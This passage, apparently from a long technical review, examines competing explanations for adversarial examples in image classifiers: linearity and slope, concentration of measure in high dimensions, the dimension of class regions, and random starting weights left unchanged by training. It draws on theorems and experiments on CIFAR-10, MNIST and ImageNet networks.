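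Those results cover fully connected networks, but most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the one-step result to random convolutional networks. An earlier proof for such networks had shown that a longer perturbation exists but gave no way to find it. The main difficulty in the new proof was showing that a convolutional layer, which has few independent random weights, does not enormously amplify any pattern. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into frequencies and bounded the amplification of each one separately.

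| Result | Random network | Main restriction | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers, ReLU or smooth | Width less than exponential in n | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | No layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One gradient step |
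| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, two or more layers, most activations | Width must grow with n | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activations but not ReLU | Width must not grow much from layer to layer | One gradient step |

In every case, the perturbation is about 1/√n as long as the image, up to constant or slowly growing factors. Daniely and Mehalel point out that this is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear function is very unlikely to change sign over a much shorter distance. For two-layer ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues could replace the gradient with one fixed direction that works for different images.

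The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues weakens with depth because its constants grow exponentially with the number of layers. They also prove that if the depth grows as a power of n, a random network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its predicted class hardly ever changes.

### From random weights to trained ones

All five theorems concern untrained networks, whose input gradient is entirely gradient noise. The theorems therefore prove that noise spread over many pixels is enough to make a network fragile, which fits both explanations equally well. They also rely on the output being small, but training pushes the outputs for training images away from zero.

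*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the result for random networks to some trained ones. In lazy training, which theorists often study because it is easy to analyse, a network is so wide that it can fit its data while its weights hardly move from their random starting values. Wang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained this way is still vulnerable, as a random one is. With a perturbation about 1/√n as long as the input, an attacker can make it wrong on at least 90% of inputs. The proof applies to any training method, including adversarial training, that keeps the weights this close to their starting values.

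For an input of n values, the theorem requires a width of at least n^2.4 and at most about e^(n^0.24). If its unspecified constants are set to 1, no width meets both conditions for a CIFAR-10 image, because the lower limit is about 230 million units and the upper limit about 960. With the same constants, the conditions become compatible only from about 3 million input values, equivalent to a colour image of about one megapixel, and image classifiers usually work on much smaller inputs. The experiments of Wang and colleagues are more informative than this calculation. Robust accuracy dropped sharply at a perturbation size of about 1/√n, as the theory predicts, but it rose when they let the weights move farther from their starting values. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks whose weights move a long way, as they do in ordinary training.

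*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) drops the requirement that the weights stay near their starting values. Its proof covers two-layer ReLU networks that classify their training set perfectly. According to Montanari and Wu's summary, the training set can have no more than about √n examples, where n is the number of input values per image. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the limit is about 55 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The proof perturbs inputs in the direction of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. This direction comes from the data, so random starting weights cannot be the only source of the networks' vulnerability.

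A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that the predicted scale also applies to some trained networks. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, and scaled each image to a length of 28. At that length, the theory predicts perturbations of about one unit. Gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units for most of the 1,000 images tested.

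### Measurements on trained networks

One-step attacks work on trained networks, but attacks with several steps work much better. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network before and after 20 extra epochs of training on adversarial examples. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly when the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 grey levels. The DeepFool attack repeatedly makes a straight-line approximation of the network and moves the image to where that approximation places the nearest class boundary.

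| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

If the loss were exactly linear within the size limit, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and PGD could not improve on it. The ordinary network classified about 95% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM lowered its accuracy by 57 percentage points, to about 38%, and PGD lowered it nearly to zero. Linearity explains the larger part of this drop, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli count the rest as evidence against the linear account.

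Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how large a perturbation can be before a linear approximation of the network fails. They tested seven image encoders, the parts of networks that turn a picture into a list of features, on 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, they looked for the smallest perturbation at which the features departed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in size or direction. In random directions, the median size of this perturbation was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. In the most sensitive direction, an even smaller perturbation was enough, and at about one grey level the features had typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted.

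The first-order estimate is therefore unreliable at the common limit of eight grey levels. Even the perturbations that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used are too large for the encoders to behave linearly on most images. But the argument needs linearity only over the flip distance, which is also tiny in ordinary networks.

The first step of DeepFool is a good test of linearity because its length is the flip distance of the linear approximation plus 2%. In four ImageNet classifiers, Szymkowiak and colleagues found a median length of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, which is too small for an image file to store. The step changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, but it typically moved the score by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. Because the margin is only 2%, even a step that produces 94% of the predicted change falls short, and DeepFool usually needed only a few more steps. Trained networks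 are therefore roughly linear over the flip distance, though not as closely as the theorems for random networks require.

Szymkowiak and colleagues examined a method for detecting unfamiliar images that moves every pixel by 0.357 grey levels according to the sign of a gradient, as FGSM does with a larger or smaller step. The method's score changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. An attacker who recomputes the gradient after each small step can correct for changes in the gradient, which plausibly explains why PGD does so much better than FGSM.

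Bartlett and colleagues left open whether the near-linearity of random networks survives training. Szymkowiak and colleagues' measurements suggest that training removes much of it. Before training, the linear range in random directions was 13.2 grey levels for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and 6.9 for ViT-S/16, a transformer. Training cut these to 0.12 and 0.16. ResNet-50's range was already short before training and fell from 0.26 to 0.15. The theorems for random networks are therefore a poor guide to how far a trained network stays linear.

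### The objection that robust networks are more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the loss more linear, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity made networks fragile. They compared the gradient of the loss at an image with its gradient a short distance away, and found that fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature. They concluded that linearity is "beneficial for robustness". The table above also shows the reduced curvature, since after fine-tuning, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points more than one step of FGSM.

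Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, obtained a similar result with a different measure. Their γ is the largest gap, anywhere within the size limit, between the loss and its straight-line prediction. In CIFAR-10 networks, γ was on the order of 10 after training against PGD with one or two steps, and 0.1 after training with four or more. Training against a weak attack can bend the loss so sharply that the gradient points the wrong way, which would explain catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* describes a penalty that discourages such bending. It penalises the network if the loss at a point on the line between two random points near an image differs from the linear interpolation of the losses at those two points.

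The decision boundary gets straighter too, not just the loss. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's curvature in CIFAR-10 networks. Around each test image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the image, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture. In ordinary networks, the boundary stayed close to the image throughout the space that these directions span, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

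Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether low curvature causes robustness or just accompanies it. They fine-tuned ordinary networks without adversarial examples, penalizing the change in the loss gradient over a short step. At a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 36.3% in a smaller network and to 41.4% in a larger one, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. An attack that does not use gradients did no better than PGD against the larger network, so the penalty had not simply hidden the gradient. Qin and colleagues reached 52.81% on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that combines γ with the slope of the loss. These effects are large, and they rule out the view that networks would become safe if they were less linear.

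### Slope rather than straightness

The reply to the objection is that a function can be linear and almost flat. For an exactly linear function, the distance an input must move to flip its classification is the output divided by the slope, so for a given output, a gentler slope makes the network harder to fool.

A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues separates the two effects. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the answer, the loss gradient has length s, and the loss curves most strongly, with curvature ν, in the direction of the gradient. If the loss is approximately quadratic, the shortest successful perturbation has length

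(s/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1)

With c = 1, s = 1 and ν = 4, the distance to the boundary is 0.5. Removing all the curvature doubles it to 1, and then halving the slope doubles it again to 2. Curvature brings the boundary closer, but the distance without curvature depends on the slope.

Qin and colleagues prove a related bound: a perturbation within the size limit can change the loss by at most the amount the slope predicts plus γ. When the loss is nearly linear, γ is close to zero, but the perturbation can still raise the loss a lot if the slope is steep.

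The bound also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because straightness and slope are not independent. The usual loss cannot fall below zero, so if it starts near zero at an image and slopes steeply, it must soon bend in the downhill direction. A nearly straight loss around a confidently classified image must therefore have a gentle slope. Qin and colleagues likewise argue that reducing γ can be enough to limit the whole adversarial loss. The penalties on curvature and on γ thus tend to reduce the slope as well, so their success does not show that straightness itself protects a network.

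For the same reason, a perfectly linear classifier can have a curved loss. The linear digit classifier has a score of 5, which an attacker can lower by 9.8. This raises the loss from 0.007 to 4.8, while the loss gradient predicts a rise of only 0.07, so γ is about 4.7. If the weights allowed the attacker to lower the same score by only 0.98, γ would be about 0.005, roughly a thousand times smaller. Both scores are exactly linear and differ only in slope. The high loss curvature of ordinary networks is therefore weak evidence that their scores are nonlinear.

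This does not apply to the boundary measurements of Paiton and colleagues, because the boundary is where two class scores are equal, regardless of the loss function. Adversarially trained networks do have flatter boundaries, but a flat boundary can still be close to an image, and the image is protected by its distance from the boundary.

Szymkowiak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the reply. They compared versions of ResNet-50 trained against increasingly large perturbations. The range over which the features followed the linear prediction stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels. The squared size of the predicted response to a random perturbation fell by a factor of about 1,700, so the response itself became about 41 times smaller. By this measure, adversarial training reduced the slope without lengthening the linear range. The measurement concerns features and random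 directions, so it does not contradict the findings that the loss and the boundary become straighter.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks whose activation functions differ in curvature. Robust accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between about 4 and 10 and lower outside that range, so less curvature is not always better. According to the paper, too little curvature limits what the network can represent, while too much makes the loss surface sharper. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' point that a robust network needs some nonlinearity.

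The claim that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples therefore needs qualification. When the number of inputs n is large, many small gradient entries can add up to a steep slope, and near-linearity lets an attacker exploit that slope with one or a few gradient steps. Neither property explains why ordinary training leaves the entries as large as it does, since adversarial training can make them much smaller in a network with the same number of inputs.

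## The argument from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces

In another version of the dimensional explanation, adversarial examples result from properties of the space and the data, not from a steep slope in the classifier. On this view, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any way of dividing the inputs into classes leaves most of them close to a misclassified input or a class boundary. Removing gradient noise would then help very little.

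### Why most of a sphere lies near its equator

Any point on a sphere of radius 1 can be chosen as the north pole, so that heights run from 1 at the pole to 0 at the equator. In three dimensions, a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface has its edge at a height of 0.98. In n dimensions, a point's height is one of n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a random point's height is typically only about 1/√n. With 500 dimensions, 99% of the surface lies within 0.12 of height zero, and a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of 0.10. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it reaches down to 0.04.

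Suppose a classifier is wrong inside this cap and right everywhere else. It is 99% accurate, but a typical point lies near the equator and therefore close to the cap. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all the volume lies close to any region that is not extremely small. By a classical theorem, an error region with the same area but any other shape would be even closer, on average, to the other points of the sphere.

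### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a classification task on this fact. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

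The researchers then attacked the network with a version of PGD that returned to the same sphere after every step, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error they could find was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that no classifier can do much better at a given error rate. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

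z/√n

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the limit is 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about two in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks, covering three designs and five sizes of training set, and found distances close to the limit in all three designs.

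The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. A classifier that checks whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 is always right, and an attacker has to move a point by at least 0.15 to fool it, however many dimensions there are. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network of squared units that can represent such a solution. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors if they all lie between 0.59 and 1. Training found a perfect solution when the data was unlimited. With a million examples, well over half of the coefficients ended up outside that range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million test points because the effects of the wrong coefficients mostly cancelled out. Even when the researchers started from a perfect solution, ordinary training produced adversarial examples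 within 1,000 steps. Training minimises the average loss, which errors this rare barely affect. In this task, high dimensionality makes errors hard to detect and places them close to most points, but the errors exist because training did not find a perfect solution.

The limit does not carry over to real digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST by slicing off 1% of the digits along a direction in which digits vary greatly, and the average digit was 6.59 away from it. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the data would allow errors to be about five times as far away. A similar region along a direction in which digits hardly vary contained only 0.01% of them, yet its average distance was 0.084. All directions are alike on a sphere, but the distance from digits to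 errors depends heavily on which directions the classifier is sensitive to, and the geometry of the space does not determine those directions.

### Errors in random noise

The assumption that inputs are spread out in all directions does hold for images with added Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues used this to extend their argument about errors in noise from linear classifiers to all classifiers. In their example of a 1% error rate in noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's error region. The five networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made noisy images more robust mainly by reducing errors in noise.

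The proof is about the noisy copies. The argument extends to the original image only if the boundary is also roughly flat, as it was in most of the networks that Ford and colleagues measured. In principle, a classifier could classify every image near the original correctly and still make errors farther out, where the noisy copies lie. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues was an exception of this kind, since it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better on noisy images.

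Errors on noisy images are also hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The remaining errors are thus largely a failure to generalise to new images.

### A bound for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The classifier can assign more than half of this cube to at most one class. For any other class, the rest of the cube is so large that, by concentration of measure, nearly every point in the cube is within a short distance ε of it. Images of that class that no change of size ε or less can move into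 another class must therefore lie in the small remaining volume.

How many fit depends on how densely the class fills that volume. Let U be the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, compared with a density of 1 if the class were spread evenly. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

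This version includes a correction that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made to the exponent. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and setting ε to 1 gives a probability of 99.3%. A perturbation of that length changes a typical pixel value by 4.6 steps out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 image, but by 0.7 steps in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The formula does not contain n, but in a larger image the same length is spread over more pixels.

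The guarantee is much weaker for the max norm. At the usual limit of 8/255, the formula's lower bound on the probability is negative, and therefore uninformative, even for an evenly spread class. A better proof could not improve the bound much, because a classifier that only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey would be vulnerable on just 6% of evenly spread images.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They imagined enlarging MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. The shortest perturbation that defeats every possible classifier then becomes b times as long, so the change per pixel stays the same. This is because a classifier for either size can handle the other by enlarging the image or averaging each block. They also compared CIFAR-10 images,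 which have 3,072 dimensions, with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U.

### Image classes are not spread out

The cube bound is informative only if U is moderate, and U is enormous for real images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume. An image is safe from perturbations of length ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Removing a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume. Nearly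 all images of the class must fit into what remains of its region after a layer ε thick is removed, and the volume of that remainder is at most a constant times e^(−εn).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property localization, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be packed into the same small volume. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the volumes are also far enough apart that little of any class lies within 2ε of another class's volume. In one of their examples, one class is packed so densely around a single point of a sphere that its peak density is infinite, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' bound then gives no information, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly.

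In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three image collections. For each class, they fitted a box around all the images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

so that the volume is e^(−λn) and a typical side of the box has length e^(−λ). The table gives the average λ over the classes of each collection.

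| Collection | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds, 15 kinds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food, 30 dishes | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated images, 10 generators | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For the seeds, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. A class confined to a box of volume e^(−λn) must reach a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, so U is at least that large. Substituting this into the cube bound shows that the probability it guarantees is at most

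1 − e^(λn − πε²) / (2πε)

For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, λn is 0.80 × 3,072, or about 2,458. The attacks in the same paper typically needed a mean squared change per pixel of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The larger value corresponds to an ε of 0.55, which makes πε² about 1. The lower bound on the probability is then 1 − 10¹⁰⁶⁶, which is negative and so gives no information. The bound becomes positive only when ε reaches about 28, enough to change a typical pixel value by half the brightness range. At 96 by 96 pixels, the change would have to be nearly the whole range.

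The values of λ are rough because the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered copies of each by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing them, but at 96 by 96 pixels, the resulting 30,000 images per class barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions. Some sides of the box may be short only because there were too few independent images, which could account for part of the rise in λ. The conclusion about the bound is much safer, because at 32 by 32 pixels it would hold even if λ were a thousand times smaller.

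Shafahi and colleagues anticipated that images might lie on a thin manifold, where the density is infinite. They suggested thickening the manifold by adding a little random noise to every pixel and applying the theorem to the noisy images. But if the noise is faint, the thickened class still fills very little of the cube, so U remains very large.

There is also evidence that image classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) compares the distance between images of different classes with the limits researchers usually place on the size of an attacker's changes. Apart from a handful of very noisy images, the smallest distances in four image collections were three to seven times the limit. In MNIST, the closest two training digits of different classes were 0.737 apart, compared with a limit of 0.1. A larger sample could contain closer pairs.

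A more direct test is to estimate how much robustness the data would allow. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to do this from a sample of images, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the method in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched for an error region that contains a given share of the images, with as few others as possible close enough for an attacker to move into it. For CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, they found a region that would leave more than 93% of images safe, up from about 82% with the earlier method. The best network in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the main cause of adversarial examples in these image collections. They did not construct a classifier that achieves 93%, and doing so may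 be much harder than showing that the data allow it.

If the distribution of natural images allows so much robustness, adversarial examples may arise from the rest of the cube. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, the remaining test errors were mostly close to that boundary, but adversarial examples existed almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to the data manifold removed 90% of them. The two-spheres task, by contrast, had many adversarial examples on the manifold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier at higher resolution even as the classes became more localized, which makes it harder to explain the attacks by the spread of the data alone.

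### The regions that a network confidently assigns to a class

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial examples exist because a network's perceptual manifold for a class extends in so many dimensions that it passes close to every image, including images of other classes. They define this manifold as the set of all inputs in the cube to which the network gives that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%.

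To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly move it a small step in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class, and reset any pixel value that leaves the legal range. They stop when the probability passes the threshold. After collecting many such images, they estimate the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If v₁ to vₙ are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

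(v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

which equals n if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In many dimensions these distances are nearly equal. This method underestimates high dimensions when samples are scarce.

| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
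|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The often-quoted contrast between 3,060 and 20 therefore mixes two measures, but the gap is large on either one. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The region for a string of random letters had about as high a dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", so the text does not have to describe anything for its region to have a high dimension.

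The link from dimension to fragility comes from a simple model. Suppose the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the n dimensions and has a random centre. The expected squared L2 distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(n − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's half-axes, and the second term counts as zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The factor 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. In the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts towards the distance.

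The squared distance between a CIFAR-10 image and an ellipsoid with few dimensions is about 500, close to that between two random points. According to Salvatore and colleagues, it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid's dimension d reaches 3,072, although their formula gives about 11 for the half-axes they chose. Both values are too large to explain adversarial examples by themselves, since an attacker who moves every pixel by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3.

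If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy. The participation ratio was about 250 in the most robust networks. The samples also ended up farther from their starting noise when the dimension was lower. When sampling began from natural images, the distances were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern across networks. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

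All these networks take the same 3,072 input values, so the number of inputs does not fix the dimension of the perceptual manifold. Salvatore and colleagues say their hypothesis differs from earlier geometric ones in this way, because training can change the perceptual manifold. The hypothesis therefore attributes much of the fragility to the classifier rather than to the input space. However, a correlation does not show that the dimension causes the fragility, since adversarial training could change both. The relation is also loose, because a network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class.

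### Objections to the dimension estimates

One published criticism is that the estimates depend heavily on where the sampling starts. Starting from images of a single uniform colour instead of noise gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13, though neither is a plausible dimension for the whole region. The distances that Salvatore and colleagues measured suggest a reason. In ordinary networks, the samples had moved very little from their starting noise when they passed the threshold. Such noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, so a participation ratio of 3,060 may mostly describe the noise. The short distance is still evidence that confident regions for every class lie close to almost any noise image.

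The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because the set of images that people would call cats is much larger than the set of natural cat photographs. People still see a cat, for example, in a photograph with faint noise added. When the critic added noise to images, both estimates for the human side rose to about 250. A high dimension also doesn't imply a large volume, since a set of very thin tubes could run close to every point in the cube and still fill almost none of it.

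Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided the noisy starting point in an earlier measurement, reported in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* They took random slices through the input space, each passing through a training image, and searched each slice for an input that the network confidently assigned to a chosen class. If slices with few dimensions usually contain such an input, the class region must have many dimensions. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, they estimated more than 3,000 dimensions for every class, regardless of the starting images. This supports the claim that the regions extend in nearly all directions, at least by this definition of dimension.

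But Fort and colleagues also found that networks more robust to corrupted images had class regions of higher dimension, the opposite of the 2026 trend for adversarial robustness. The findings do not directly contradict each other, because the two papers test different kinds of robustness and measure dimension differently. Still, they make it unlikely that the dimension of a class region alone determines how fragile a network is.

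## Gradient noise left over from training

The network and its training must determine which directions a classifier is sensitive to, because the geometry of the input space does not. The gradient-noise explanation is strongest on this point. A network's weights start as random numbers, so its input gradient is at first only noise. Training corrects the weights only in directions in which the training images vary. The random starting weights remain in all other directions, and an attacker can exploit them.

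### Why some weights never change

A unit in the first layer of a network multiplies the image by its weights and adds a constant, giving z = w·x + b. The weights affect the loss, L, only through z, so the loss changes with the weight of pixel j at the rate (∂L/∂z) × xⱼ. One step of gradient descent on an image x therefore replaces w with

w − η × (∂L/∂z) × x

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The change is a multiple of the image itself. If a pixel is zero in every training image, its weight never moves.

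The same holds for combinations of pixels. After any number of steps, w equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of training images, so the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training images never changes. For example, if several pixels have the same nonzero value in every training image, their weights all change by the same amount, so the random differences between them remain.

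Suppose that 100 border pixels are zero in every training digit, and that a linear classifier's weights for them started as normally distributed random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.04. That is close to the usual choice of 1/√n for 784 inputs. The average absolute weight is then 0.032. With ε = 0.25, an attacker who moves each border pixel in the more damaging direction shifts the score by

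100 × 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.8

although none of these weights contains any information about digits. (If pixel values cannot go below zero, only about half of the pixels are useful and the shift is 0.4.) Random signs would typically shift the score by 0.1. A shift of 0.8 lowers a score of 5 to 4.2, which still means 98.5% confidence. But if random weights of this size remained on all 784 pixels, the shift would be 6.3, enough to change the answer. The damage from leftover weights thus depends on how many directions training leaves alone, which is where high dimensionality enters this explanation too.

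Skycak gives an informal demonstration in *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*. He trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and computed the image that would most excite each of several units. Even after training, these images looked like random noise. When he instead averaged the training digits, weighting each by how strongly it excited the unit, the results looked much more like digits. The units had become selective among digits but remained sensitive to patterns that no digit contains. But the noisy look alone does not prove that these patterns are leftovers, because overfitting can also produce it.

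### A theorem for images confined to a subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned the argument into a theorem. They assume all images lie in a flat subspace of the input space, which leaves ℓ of the n dimensions unused. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with standard random starting weights, and training changes only that layer. Their proof allows any number of training examples and any amount of training, whereas the earlier proof for trained networks limited the training set to about √n examples.

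Let p be the share of hidden units that are active, meaning that they receive a positive input, for a given image. With high probability, the part of the input gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

√(pℓ / 2n)

and at most twice that. For digits confined to 32 of 784 dimensions, with half of the units active, the length is between 0.49 and 0.98. If the network's output is 2, the straight-line estimate of the distance needed to flip its answer is between 2 and 4. The image itself has a length of about 28 if its pixel values are around 1.

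A steep gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, since hidden units may switch on or off as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation directly. They added up the leftover weights of every hidden unit that pushes the output towards the other class and subtracted those of the units that push it the opposite way. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this perturbation excites each unit in the first group with little interference from the rest. Its direction is the same for every image in the subspace, and only its length depends on the image.

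The required perturbation length grows with the network's output. But training effectively stops once the outputs are moderately large, because the loss is then almost flat. So for the images nearest the boundary, the perturbation becomes tiny relative to the image as n grows. The proof guarantees little at realistic sizes, because it requires ℓ to be so much larger than the number of hidden units that, with 784 inputs, it covers only networks with at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of the proof, and the bound on the gradient holds without it.

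### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover weights are the problem, shrinking them should help, and Melamed and colleagues propose two ways to do it. The first is to initialize the network with smaller weights. Reducing their standard deviation from 1/√n to 1/(n√2), a factor of about 40 for a digit image, limits the gradient outside the subspace to 1/√n. An attacker who changes the image only in directions outside the subspace then needs a perturbation with about the same norm as the image.

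The other is L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Every training step then multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and the data provide no gradient to increase them again. After T steps, they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their original size. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a 40-fold reduction takes about 74,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues first tried both remedies on 7 points on a line in a plane and on 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional space. With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line or plane. Either remedy moved it much farther away. They then trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They shrank the starting weights in each network's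 first layer and attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to fool when the attacker could move points in any direction or only outside the subspace containing the data, but made almost no difference when the attacker had to stay inside it.

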